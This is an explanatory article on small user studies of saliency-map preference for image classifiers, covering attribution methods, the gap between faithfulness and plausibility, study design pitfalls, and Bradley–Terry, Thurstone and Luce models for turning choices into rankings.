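# Small user studies of which saliency map people prefer, and what their results can show

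## What a saliency map is and what could make one better than another

An image classifier is a computer model that scores an image against each category in a fixed list. The category with the highest score is the model's prediction. Hospitals use classifiers on medical scans, and self-driving cars use them to detect objects. Most are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples how pixels relate to categories. Nobody writes down the rule a network learns, and reading its internal numbers reveals little about it.

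A saliency map is a picture laid over an input image, meant to show how much each region influenced the model's output for a single prediction. The procedure that computes it is called an attribution method. Dozens exist, and they often produce different maps for the same photograph and prediction. Researchers therefore show a group of people several maps (the candidates) and ask which one is best.

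*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that was deliberately trained to distinguish wolves from huskies badly. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose. The example is valuable because the flaw was planted, so we know what the classifier used, which is unusual. When it labels a husky standing in snow "wolf", an accurate saliency map of that prediction marks the snow.

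### Three ways to compute a map

Grad-CAM, the best-known method based on gradients and activations, works from inside the network. A convolutional network passes the photograph through layers of filters, and the last of these layers produces a stack of small grids. Each grid has high values where some visual pattern occurs, perhaps fur in one grid and a snowy texture in another. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, compute how much the "wolf" score would rise if each cell of a grid rose slightly (the gradient), and average this over the grid's $Z$ cells to get one weight per grid. They then add up the weighted grids and set negative values to zero:

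$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Here $y$ is the "wolf" score, $A^k$ is the $k$-th grid and $L$ is the map. In the networks they used, $L$ has only 14 by 14 cells, so it looks like a soft coloured blob when stretched to the size of the photograph.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced, needs no access to the network's interior. It cuts the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out. The classifier scores every copy. LIME then fits a simple linear model that predicts the "wolf" score from the list of visible patches, by minimising

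$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-w\cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for copy $z$, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros for visible and grey patches, and the weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. The linear model is a surrogate, a stand-in for the classifier in the neighbourhood of this one photograph. The map shows the few patches with the largest positive weights $w$ and greys out the rest.

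Shapley-value methods borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models under the name SHAP. In an image the players are regions and the payoff is the score. A region's share is the change in the score when that region joins the visible ones, averaged over every order in which the regions could join:

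$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $M$ is the number of regions, $S$ runs over all sets of the other regions, and $v(S)$ is the score when only $S$ is visible. Suppose the husky photograph has two regions, with these invented "wolf" scores: 0.1 with both hidden, 0.7 with only the snow visible, 0.2 with only the dog visible and 0.9 with both visible. The snow adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.65. The dog's share, calculated the same way, is 0.15. The two shares add up to the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The number of combinations doubles with every added region, so in practice the methods sample them.

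### Why the maps disagree

A gradient measures the slope at one point, whereas LIME and SHAP compare scores with regions present and absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a one-line example in which these two approaches give very different results. The output is $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$, and the actual input has $x=1$. Removing the feature ($x=0$) lowers the output by 0.993, yet the slope at $x=1$ is only 0.034. If snow affected the score in this way, and the classifier was already near its maximum score, a map of raw gradients would show the snow as almost irrelevant, while a method that hides the snow would show it as decisive.

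Methods that hide regions of an image must fill them with something. Ribeiro and his co-authors grey the patch out, while Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as filling it with the average of its neighbours. For the husky the difference could be large, since a patch of snow filled with the average of the surrounding snow is still white. Changing the units also changes the explanation, as Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) point out in *MorphoSHAP*, because the units are the players in the Shapley calculation. They compute Shapley values over nested shapes found in the image instead of pixels or superpixels.

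Sometimes the maps are suited to different questions. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that "Why husky?" and "why husky and not shih-tzu?" call for different maps. Fur texture may separate the two breeds but be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat. Sarpong and Commey even write that agreement between some commonly compared methods would be strange. Two conflicting maps can therefore both be correct, each about a different quantity, and it may be impossible to say which is right until someone specifies the question.

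For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. In a follow-up survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses showed that the person either used an arbitrary rule to resolve disagreements, such as sticking with a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

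### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

"Best" can mean at least three things. One is faithfulness, which is how accurately a map shows what the model used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, says the map should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. A map of the husky can fail by leaving out the snow or by adding the ears. The usual tests involve no human judge. For example, *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) removes pixels from mammograms and compares how much the classifier's score falls when the most strongly marked pixels are removed first with how much it falls when the least marked are removed first. An uninformative map gets a zero on this test. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, since any map simplifies the model.

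Plausibility is how well a map matches what a person expects a good explanation to show. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how convincing the explanation is to humans. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful. Plausibility depends on the viewer as well as the map. For example, someone who already suspects that the classifier relies on backgrounds will find a map of the snow convincing.

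Usefulness is how much a map improves a person's performance on a task with a right answer, such as predicting which photographs the classifier will get wrong or picking the more reliable of two classifiers. A map can be useful for one task and not another. Measuring its usefulness requires comparing people who have the map with people who do the same task without it or with a different map.

A map can have any one of these qualities and lack another. The snow map is faithful, but it looks like a mistake to a viewer who expects to see a muzzle and pointed ears. A neat outline of the dog would look right to that viewer but misrepresent what the model relied on. Sarpong and Commey warn that a common automatic check can miss the same error. It measures how much the map overlaps a box that a person drew around the object, and the overlap can be perfect even when the model relies on something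 outside the box.

A saliency map can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text classifier by highlighting words. The system highlights random content words when the classifier is correct and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. Users soon trust the explanations that look sensible and distrust those that don't, so they make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output. A map may also be accurate but unhelpful. Selvaraju et al. note that a Grad-CAM map for the category "tiger cat" covers the cat well enough but is too coarse to show why the network chose that kind of cat, so it doesn't help a person who has to name the distinguishing feature.

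The husky experiment shows that a map's plausibility and its usefulness can differ. Ribeiro and his co-authors showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct, and asked whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart. The researchers then showed the students the same photographs with LIME maps and asked again.

| | Before the maps | With the maps |
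|---|---|---|
| Trusted the faulty classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Maps that mark the background where one would expect an animal helped people find the flaw. No group took a second look at the photographs without maps, so some of the improvement may come from the second look alone, though a jump from 12 to 25 is a lot to put down to that. A map that traced the dog's head in every photograph would please more viewers and would have taught these students nothing. Selvaraju and his co-authors report a milder case with two older gradient methods. They found the maps of Guided Backpropagation more aesthetically pleasing than those of Deconvolution, but online workers who had to tell from the map which of two objects it depicted were right 44% of the time with the prettier maps and 53% with the others. (The verdict on looks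 was the researchers' own, and being pretty is only a cousin of being plausible.)

### Preference, and why researchers measure it

Preference, the fourth criterion, is a person's choice among the maps shown. Unlike the other three, it is comparative by definition, so a map can win because the others were poor and can lose its lead when another map is added.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), people saw three maps side by side, each from a differently trained version of a classifier. One map was chosen as the most comprehensible by 58% of them, and the other two by 27% and 15%. They criticised the least popular map for "highlighting irrelevant pixels" and praised the most popular because it "better matches the object". But a viewer who does not know what the classifier used cannot tell which pixels were irrelevant to it. The viewer can only see which pixels lie off the object,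 and in the husky photograph those were the pixels the classifier used.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that, of the three qualities, human judgement measures plausibility. They say it should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This is an argument from principle, and people's preferences could still correlate with faithfulness or with better performance on a task if the maps that look right also happen to be accurate or helpful. Only experiments can settle whether they do.

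Despite that objection, the inventors of new attribution methods keep running preference studies, partly because they usually can't check a map against the model's true reasons. Krishna and his co-authors observe that these reasons are typically unavailable in real applications. The husky classifier is an exception because someone deliberately trained it to make its decisions for a known reason.

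The automatic scores meant to fill the gap contradict one another. A popular one, deletion, replaces the most strongly marked pixels step by step and rates a map higher if the model's score falls quickly. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) computed it for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed depending on whether the pixels were replaced with noise, a flat colour, shuffled pixels or something else. The paper also proves that even for a linear model, replacing pixels with zeros makes one group of methods optimal, while adding random noise makes another group optimal. A method's winning deletion score therefore depends on which replacement the author chose, knowingly or not. Different kinds of evaluation also disagree. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three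 methods with 166 participants. Questionnaires on trust and satisfaction showed no difference, a task with right answers favoured Grad-CAM, and the automatic scores favoured Guided Backpropagation.

The remaining reason is that explanations are meant for people. Prabhakaran and his co-authors give this reason for their own preference study, saying that automatic scores may measure faithfulness but not whether a human can interpret the result. Lundberg and Lee made a related assumption when they tested SHAP, that good explanations should agree with those of humans who understand the model. Their participants did understand it. One model was a sickness score that depended on fever and cough, and participants divided the credit for the score between the two symptoms. Agreement with such people is some evidence of faithfulness. But participants in a typical saliency study see a photograph, a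 label and a few coloured overlays, and they know nothing about how the network arrived at the label.

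## How a study of preferences between saliency maps is designed

Participants who know nothing about the network can judge only what the researcher shows them, so what a vote for a map means depends largely on the study's design.

### Methods, images and people

In most of these studies, the researchers compare a method they invented with well-known ones. *Saliency Cards* (2022) reports on eight users of saliency maps, all of whom chose their methods based on popularity in earlier work. Two also considered ease of implementation. If study designers choose competing methods the same way, a new method that wins has beaten well-known methods, but not necessarily strong ones.

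Each method also has settings that affect its maps, such as the algorithm LIME uses to cut the photograph into patches. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, in *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), had to experiment before LIME gave acceptable maps, and they found that it could produce a different map each time they ran it on the same input. A method's inventors know its best settings and may leave the other methods on their defaults. Even careful researchers end up judging by eye when a map is good enough, so their own preferences shape the maps before any participant sees them. It is safer to choose the settings by a stated rule, using photographs that participants will never see.

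The choice of photographs can also bias the comparison. The study that introduced Grad-CAM++ (2017), a refinement of Grad-CAM, used 250 photographs from the five categories that the classifier recognised best. On such photographs the classifier probably relies on the object itself, so the map that people like and the accurate map will often coincide. Photographs that the classifier gets wrong, such as a husky it mistakes for a wolf, would rarely be in that sample. Some researchers show only correct predictions. This is reasonable, since a wrong label may put people off a good map, but it leaves out the cases where people most want an explanation. The systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reports that which method best helps people with a task can depend on the type of image.

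Most panels consist of laypeople, either students or workers on a paid survey site. They suit a study of explanations for the general public, but are much less suitable for a study of medical scans because they can't distinguish a medically important shadow from an irrelevant one. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, recruited 49 people online and 41 college students and found no significant difference between the two groups' answers, but the task was to judge whether a map fitted a familiar object.

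Instructions reduce the differences between participants, but they also influence the answers. *FaCT* (2025), a study of the visual patterns that a network has learned, first showed participants patterns that one would consider interpretable or uninterpretable, and explained why. This gives everyone the same idea of the task, but it also teaches them the researchers' taste, so their answers will partly reflect how well they learned it.

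### What the question asks

Studies word the question differently. *Grad-CAM++* asked 13 people which map "best described the object" and reported the votes as trust in the model. *SS-CAM* (2020) asked ten people with no knowledge of deep learning to choose the better visual explanation of the object from six maps, and also interpreted the result as trust. *ShapBPT* (2026) asked 20 people to order four maps "from most to least helpful". *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods* (2020), which used pictures of LEGO, asked ten people which map made them trust the system more. *MorphoSHAP* asked for the "clearest and most accurate explanation".

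These are different questions. Suppose, for example, that a classifier labels a photo of a husky in the snow "wolf", and we compare two saliency maps, one marking the snow and the other tracing the dog.

- If the question is which map best describes the object, the dog map has to win, because snow is not the object.
- If the question is which map is most helpful, the answer depends on the purpose. The snow map helps someone who is looking for the classifier's flaw, and the dog map helps someone who wants to find the dog.
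- If the question is which map makes you trust the system more, the dog map wins again, and this time the result is perverse. A participant who understands the snow map should trust the system less. The question penalises an accurate map for exposing a bad model.

Asking for the "clearest and most accurate" map combines two criteria that can conflict, since a blurred map may be more accurate than a crisp one. Participants also have no way to check accuracy, so they apparently judge the map by how well it matches the object. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) reports that people decided whether a map was truthful by checking whether it covered the labelled object and its parts, avoided other objects, was neither too wide nor too narrow, and had the right shape. A map of the snow would fail every one of these tests, even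 if the model relied on the snow. Mentioning truth in the question therefore doesn't turn a judgment of plausibility into one of faithfulness.

The LEGO researchers also hid the model's prediction so that participants would not be swayed by whether it was right. Participants chose Grad-CAM's maps 80% of the time. But because they didn't know what the model had predicted, they could only judge whether a map picked out something sensible, not whether it explained the prediction.

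Piloting the wording on a few people can catch some of these problems. Koesten, Dimmery and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective visualization experiences*, planned to ask whether a chart was easy to read. Some pilot participants took this to mean that the labels were legible and did not consider the chart's message. The researchers instead asked whether the chart would be easy to explain to another person.

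### Choices that have a right answer

Some studies that look like preference studies ask a question that has a correct answer. In 2017 Selvaraju and colleagues ran two such studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For the first, they took photographs with exactly two labelled kinds of object, such as a horse and a person, and computed a separate map for each kind. They showed the maps to 43 workers and asked which of the two categories each map depicted. The study used 360 maps, one from each of four methods for 90 combinations of photograph and category, and collected nine answers per map.

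In this test, Guided Backpropagation scored 44% and Deconvolution 53%. Both rose to 61% when the researchers multiplied their maps pixel by pixel with Grad-CAM maps. Guided Grad-CAM is their name for the combination with Guided Backpropagation. Guessing between two categories gives 50%, so the plain Guided Backpropagation maps did not help workers identify which object the map was for. According to the researchers, this is because the method draws nearly the same picture for both categories. People asked only which map they preferred could easily have missed this, because a crisp picture of a horse and a rider looks like a good explanation of either.

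In the second study, 54 workers compared two classifiers, VGG-16 and AlexNet. They saw one map from each classifier, both drawn by the same method, for a photograph that both had labelled correctly. They then rated which classifier was more reliable, from +2 (clearly the first) to −2 (clearly the second), with 0 for no difference. VGG-16 was the better model, scoring 79 against 69 on a standard measure of accuracy. Workers favoured it by 1.00 on average when they saw Guided Backpropagation maps and by 1.27 when they saw Guided Grad-CAM maps. The study thus compares methods by how well each lets people identify the better model, without asking which method they like. However, VGG-16 is the right answer only overall, because on any single photograph both classifiers had given the correct label and either could have had the better reason for it.

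*Taking a HINT* (2019) used the same five-point scale as the 2017 study, with 42 workers giving 1,000 answers on 200 pairs of maps. The workers compared two versions of a model that writes captions and judged which version was more "reasonable". No outside fact settles that, so the result is a preference, even though the screen looked almost the same as in the 2017 study.

A single study can ask people both to identify the object a model is focusing on and to rate the map, but it must ask for the identification before revealing the answer. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at maps of photographs that each contained at least two different objects and said which object the model was focusing on. They then learned the answer and rated how well the map had worked.

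### What each answer format records

Suppose four maps compete for one photograph, which gives six possible pairs.

| Format | What one answer records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One of two | The winner of one pair | The other five pairs, which need screens of their own |
| One of several | One map that beats the other three | The order of the losers, so a close second counts the same as a last place |
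| Top one or two | One or two favourites | The order of the two favourites; people who pick two also cast more votes |
| Full ranking | The result of all six pairs | The size of the gaps; people must also order maps that look alike to them |
| Separate ratings | A score for each map, which can be low for all | A common yardstick, since one person's 4 may be another's 3 |

Jeyakumar and colleagues and the LEGO researchers showed maps in pairs, and the participants in *SS-CAM* chose one map of six. The *MorphoSHAP* researchers asked for the top one or two, while *ShapBPT* used a full ranking. Some studies also let people answer "same" or "not sure", which changes how the results are calculated. A full ranking gives six results from one screen, but they are not six separate judgments. Someone who cares only about the winner may rank the rest more or less at random.

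When Zhao and colleagues had people rate maps one at a time in early trials, the answers varied a lot and depended strongly on the order in which the maps appeared. The researchers switched to showing nine versions together so that people could compare them.

Whether people rate pictures one at a time or choose between them can also change which features seem to matter. The evidence for this comes from charts, not saliency maps. Koesten and colleagues made bar charts of invented weather data, with vertical or horizontal bars, in blue or grey, and with or without a named source. In one study, 86 students rated charts one at a time on a five-point scale. In another, 127 students chose between two charts.

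When students rated single charts, naming a source raised the trustworthiness rating by more than half a point, vertical bars by about a fifth of a point and colour by one or two tenths. When they chose between two charts, vertical bars raised a chart's chance of being chosen by 40 to 50 percentage points and colour by 20 to 30. Naming a source had only a small effect on trust, which the researchers could detect only when the two charts were otherwise identical. They warn against comparing the sizes of the effects across the two studies, but the effects can still be ranked within each study, and the ranking changed.

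Their explanation is that people who see two pictures side by side look for the most obvious difference and base their choice on it. Interviews with 20 more students support this. Some never noticed the source note, and one trusted a vertical chart without a source over a horizontal chart with a source because the vertical chart looked more professional.

In *Write, Rank, or Rate*, Stokes, Lin and Bearfield (2025) tested line charts, dot plots and heatmaps, which showed each year's figure as a colour, in four study formats. First, 716 people wrote down what they took from a chart. They mentioned clusters of similar values more often with heatmaps than with the other charts, and short-term rises and falls more often with line charts. Then 233 people ranked the three chart types by how well each conveyed a given message. Line charts received 58% of the first-place rankings and had the best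 average rank for every kind of message. Rankings also correlated with familiarity (0.61 in absolute value), which people rated at 4.7 out of 5 for line charts and 1.8 for heatmaps. Familiarity need not be the cause, since line charts may be good at showing change over time.

The other two formats gave different results. When 172 people rated how strongly a message stood out in a single chart, the link between chart type and message disappeared. When 231 people ranked ready-made messages for a chart, messages about its overall shape ranked highest, although people writing in their own words had mentioned shape least. Stokes and colleagues treat the free-text answers as the benchmark, and compared with those, ranking mixed in other preferences and rating missed real differences.

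In *What Catches the Eye?*, Das, Pelia and colleagues (2026) used a conjoint study, a design from marketing research in which each option combines several features at random and the analysis estimates how much each feature contributes to the choice. Each of the 65 participants made about 12 choices between two newspaper pages with an infographic about unemployment. Whether the graphic put the unemployment figure in context, with a scale or the national average, accounted for 58.5% of the variation in preference. The type of graphic accounted for 29.2% and colour for 12.3%.

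Das and colleagues used only paired choices, so their data can't show what results another format would have given. Drawing on Koesten and colleagues, they suspect that the pairs exaggerated the preference for the leading feature, because it was also the most visible, and that ratings might produce a different order.

Saliency maps differ most visibly in sharpness and in how neatly they follow an object's outline. If people treat them as they treat charts, showing them side by side will make those differences stand out more, and people will give little weight to a small marked patch near the edge, even when the classifier relied on it. This is a guess until someone tests the same maps both side by side and one at a time, but I would be surprised if the format made no difference.

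### Blinding, order and attention checks

Researchers nearly always hide the names of the methods so that people can't vote for a name they know. Participants can still tell methods apart by the style of their maps, such as Grad-CAM's soft blobs and LIME's hard-edged patches. After a few screens, a participant may settle on a favourite style and stop looking closely.

Some people tend to choose the left-hand or first picture, so a method that always appears there gains their votes. Random placement spreads those votes evenly across methods. Das and colleagues, for example, randomized the left and right positions for each choice. If the maps themselves are chosen at random, one participant may see many from one method and few from another. *MorphoSHAP* prevented this in the part of its study that showed one map at a time, by giving everyone exactly five maps from each of four methods, in random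 order.

When people see the same item twice, the first viewing influences the second. *FaCT* tested whether attribution maps made a network's visual patterns easier to interpret, using 260 questions with maps and 200 matching questions without them. It divided the 460 questions among ten groups of participants so that nobody saw both versions of the same pattern. Only 38 people completed the survey, so about four people answered each question.

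Carelessness is hard to detect in a preference study because no answer is wrong, so researchers add some questions that have a right answer. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, one of the 31 maps each person saw fitted its object so well that anyone paying attention should have identified it, and 98% did. Zhao and colleagues made people pass four clear-cut trials before the study began. Das and colleagues excluded nobody, but they suggest checking how people choose when one option is better in every respect. With saliency maps, if "better" means a tidier fit to the object, this check will remove participants who suspect that the model uses the background.

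### How the maps are drawn

An attribution method produces a grid of numbers, which then has to be drawn as a picture. Zhao and colleagues tested how much the drawing style matters by drawing the same Grad-CAM maps in three styles. A mask shows only the pixels above a cut-off, contours join points of equal value like the lines on a hiking map, and a heatmap gives every value its own colour. Ninety people took part, 30 for each style, and each completed 60 trials. In each trial, the person saw nine drawings of one map, all in the same style but with different cut-offs or value ranges, and could tick any number of drawings that captured the object, including none.

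When a map barely overlapped the object, the drawing style made little difference to whether people accepted it. As the overlap grew, people accepted more drawings, and the number rose almost twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. In one example, a participant accepted six of nine heatmaps of a polar bear, while another accepted three of nine masks made from the same saliency values. Someone looking at a heatmap can dismiss a dim region as unimportant, but a mask either shows a region or hides it.

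People also accepted more drawings of maps that spilled over the object than of maps that covered only part of it, on average 3.6 out of nine against 2.4. A high cut-off worked best for the maps that spilled over, because it trimmed them to size, and a low one worked best for the maps that were too small, because it filled them out. A researcher can therefore get more people to prefer a method by changing the cut-off, without changing any of the numbers the method produces.

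Zhao and colleagues used one colour scale throughout, from dark red to bright yellow, so their study can't show how colour affects preference. Results from the chart studies are mixed. Students preferred blue bars to grey ones, but red and blue infographics did about equally well.

LIME's map is normally a mask and Grad-CAM's is a heatmap, which makes it harder to compare the two methods in their usual forms. The 80% preference for Grad-CAM in the LEGO study may be partly due to how the maps were drawn. Researchers can reduce this problem by drawing every map in the same style and marking the same share of pixels in each.

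### Six methods and 4,970 choices

The study by Jeyakumar and colleagues involved nearly all of these decisions, on a much larger scale than most. They compared LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM++, a plain gradient map, Anchor and explanation by example. Anchor looks for a few parts of the input that are enough to secure the prediction. Explanation by example shows training items instead of a saliency map, choosing those that most resemble the input in the activity they cause in the network's last convolutional layer. The researchers found no ready-made software for this, so they too wrote the software for one of the methods they compared.

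The study used the methods to explain model predictions on four kinds of data: small photographs in ten categories, tweets with a positive or negative mood, one-second recordings of spoken words, and heartbeat traces. It compared all six methods only on photographs, because some could not be adapted to the other data. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw an input, the model's prediction and two explanations picked at random, and chose the explanation they thought was better. Each person made between 6 and 15 choices, depending on the kind of data. After filtering, 455 people and 4,970 choices remained. The table gives how often people chose each method, as a percentage of the times it was shown.

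| Method | Photographs | Tweets | Spoken words | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation by example | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8 | – | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 | – | – |
| Plain gradient map | 39.4 | – | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Anchor | 38.9 | 25.8 | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |

Examples won easily on everything except tweets, where the nearest training tweets often seemed unrelated to the tweet in question. The result among the saliency maps for photographs is less clear, because Grad-CAM++ and LIME are three points apart and each figure has a margin of error of 4.5 points. Including examples also lowered the maps' win rates, since each map was compared with examples in about a fifth of its comparisons and usually lost. Without those comparisons, Grad-CAM++ would have won roughly 61% and LIME 57%, assuming that examples beat every map equally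 often.

Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that the examples succeeded for a reason similar to the one in the husky case. A map of an aeroplane may mark the sky because the model relied on the sky, and people would rather see the aeroplane marked. Pictures of other aeroplanes don't cause this discomfort because they don't show which part of the picture the model relied on, so they can't reveal that it was the wrong part.

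The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the paper with its reviews, which questioned most of the design. One reviewer asked whether the researchers had selected the methods for popularity, ease of implementation or a particular application. In the published paper, the researchers say they chose the methods that related work explored most often. The same reviewer wanted the study to include methods that draw more compact maps, and thought that examples had an unfair advantage because the network might have matched two photographs by their skies while the viewer would see two aeroplanes. Another wondered whether SHAP would have done better at a higher resolution, and whether the maps in general would have done better with fewer colours. A third pointed out that the study never defined "better".

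The filters also drew criticism. The researchers had removed people who answered faster than anyone could read and people who failed a fifth of the check questions. For photographs, the check asked whether the participant agreed with the model's prediction, which people could answer by looking at the photograph without looking at the explanations. For heartbeats, participants received the true label and only had to say whether the model had got it right. A reviewer objected that this measured the model's accuracy rather than whether the explanation had informed anyone. Reviewers also doubted that laypeople could judge explanations of heartbeat traces.

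The NeurIPS meta-review recommended acceptance, and three of the four reviewers found the study interesting enough even as a first step. Jeyakumar and colleagues caution that their figures show which explanations non-experts like most, not which are better. The most critical reviewer wanted a different task, in which people guess from the explanation whether the model's prediction is correct, while a control group guesses without seeing an explanation.

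## Turning individual choices into a ranking of methods

Researchers have to turn the separate choices in a preference study into a ranking of the methods. The simplest summary is the preference share, the fraction of all choices that a method receives. This share depends on how many other methods were offered and how good they were. A share of 30% is a clear loss when there are two methods, but nearly twice what random choice would give when there are six.

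Two studies included ShapBPT, a method that computes Shapley values for regions that follow the edges in the photograph. *ShapBPT*, the paper that introduced the method, compared it with Grad-CAM, LIME and an older Shapley-value method. ShapBPT received 51% of the first places and Grad-CAM 33%. When Prabhakaran and colleagues compared ShapBPT with Grad-CAM and their own MorphoSHAP, ShapBPT's share was 25%, Grad-CAM's was 15% and MorphoSHAP's was 60%.

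The addition of a popular new method is enough to explain why ShapBPT's share halved in the second study, so its maps may have been no worse there. In both studies, people chose ShapBPT about 1.6 times as often as Grad-CAM. The people, photographs and instructions differed, so this match may be partly luck. Win rates in paired studies also depend on which methods are compared. In the study by Jeyakumar and colleagues, the inclusion of explanation by example lowered the win rates of saliency maps.

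### The Bradley–Terry model

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model that takes the opponents into account. It gives each candidate a strength $\pi$, which is a positive number, and derives the chance that A beats B from their two strengths:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_B}$$

Suppose people choose map A over map B in 14 of 20 comparisons, and B over C in 14 of 20, so the odds are 7 to 3 in both cases. Strengths of 49 for A, 21 for B and 9 for C match these odds, since 49:21 and 21:9 both equal 7:3. The model then predicts that people will choose A over C with probability 49/(49+9), or about 84%, even if nobody has compared the two.

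With real data, a computer searches for the strengths at which each candidate's expected number of wins equals its actual number. This works even if some pairs are never compared, as long as comparisons link all the candidates. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) gives the example of a taste test with four versions of a product. People compared the third and fourth versions with the first and second, but not with each other. From those results, the model predicts that the third would beat the fourth about 62% of the time.

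In a small study, a map can lose every comparison. Its estimated strength in the model is then zero, which implies that nobody would ever choose it.

Suppose people do compare A with C, and A wins only 10 of 20 instead of the expected 17. No set of strengths fits all three results exactly. The best-fitting strengths give 57% for A over B, 57% for B over C and 63% for A over C. If the 60 choices are independent, chance would produce a mismatch this large about 4 times in 100, by the test of fit that Bradley describes. This casts doubt on whether the panel judged all three maps on a single scale.

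In Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fits. When it doesn't, one or more items often have a characteristic that the others lack, and this sways people whenever those items appear. A crisp outline could have this effect in a saliency map.

Disagreement among the participants can produce the same misfit. If half of them rank the maps A > B > C, a fifth B > C > A, another fifth C > A > B, and a tenth C > B > A, then 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 50% prefer A to C. No single set of strengths describes the group, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

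Pooling the data can also hide strong preferences. In an example from 1952 that Bradley repeats, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. When the judges' choices are combined, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which looks like indifference. A saliency study could produce the same result if some participants like blobs and others like outlines.

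### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had arrived at a very similar model in 1927, starting from how people perceive things. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, assumed that the quality a person sees in something, such as a sample of handwriting, fluctuates from one look to the next. Someone who compares two samples picks the one that seems better at that moment. In the simplest version, the fluctuations follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are equally large for every sample. The distance between two samples on the scale of perceived quality is then

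$$S_A-S_B=\sqrt{2}\,x_{AB}$$

where $x_{AB}$ is the point on the standard bell curve that has the observed share of A's wins below it. For 70%, $x_{AB}$ is 0.52, so A is 0.74 units above B. If B is also 0.74 above C, A is 1.48 above C and should win 85% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gave 84%. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, notes that such near-identical predictions are the rule for pairs, so it hardly matters which of the two models a researcher uses.

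Thurstone noted that the simple version of the law assumes a good sample doesn't make its neighbour look worse. If it does, the formula exaggerates the distance between them, though Thurstone expected the effect to be slight for things as complex as handwriting. Applying the law to a group also requires that the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. The two camps in the pork example would violate this assumption.

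Both models imply that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two win rates. The result of 10 out of 20 breaks this rule, because A should have won at least 14. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested the rule on language models' choices and found significant violations for every model and dataset. Whether people choosing between saliency maps violate it as often is an open question, but researchers can check with only a table of how often each map beat each of the others.

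### Near-copies and split votes

Many studies show more than two maps at once. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for such choices, known as Luce's choice axiom. It says that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is on offer. Each option $s$ then has a value $v_s$, and the chance of choosing it from a set $A$ is

$$P(s\text{ from }A)=\frac{v_s}{\sum_{t\in A}v_t}$$

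With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The ratio between ShapBPT and Grad-CAM stayed at 1.6, as the axiom predicts when an added method takes the same fraction of votes from each.

The axiom fails when a new option closely resembles an existing one. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer B, a soft blob, to A, a patch with hard edges. The researcher then adds a second blob that looks almost the same as B. The 40 people who preferred A still choose it, while the other 60 split between the two blobs.

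| | A | B | Near-copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copy | 40 | 60 | – |
| With the copy, according to the axiom | 25 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| With the copy, if B's supporters split | 40 | 30 | 30 |

A now has the largest preference share, although 60 of the 100 people would still choose either blob over it.

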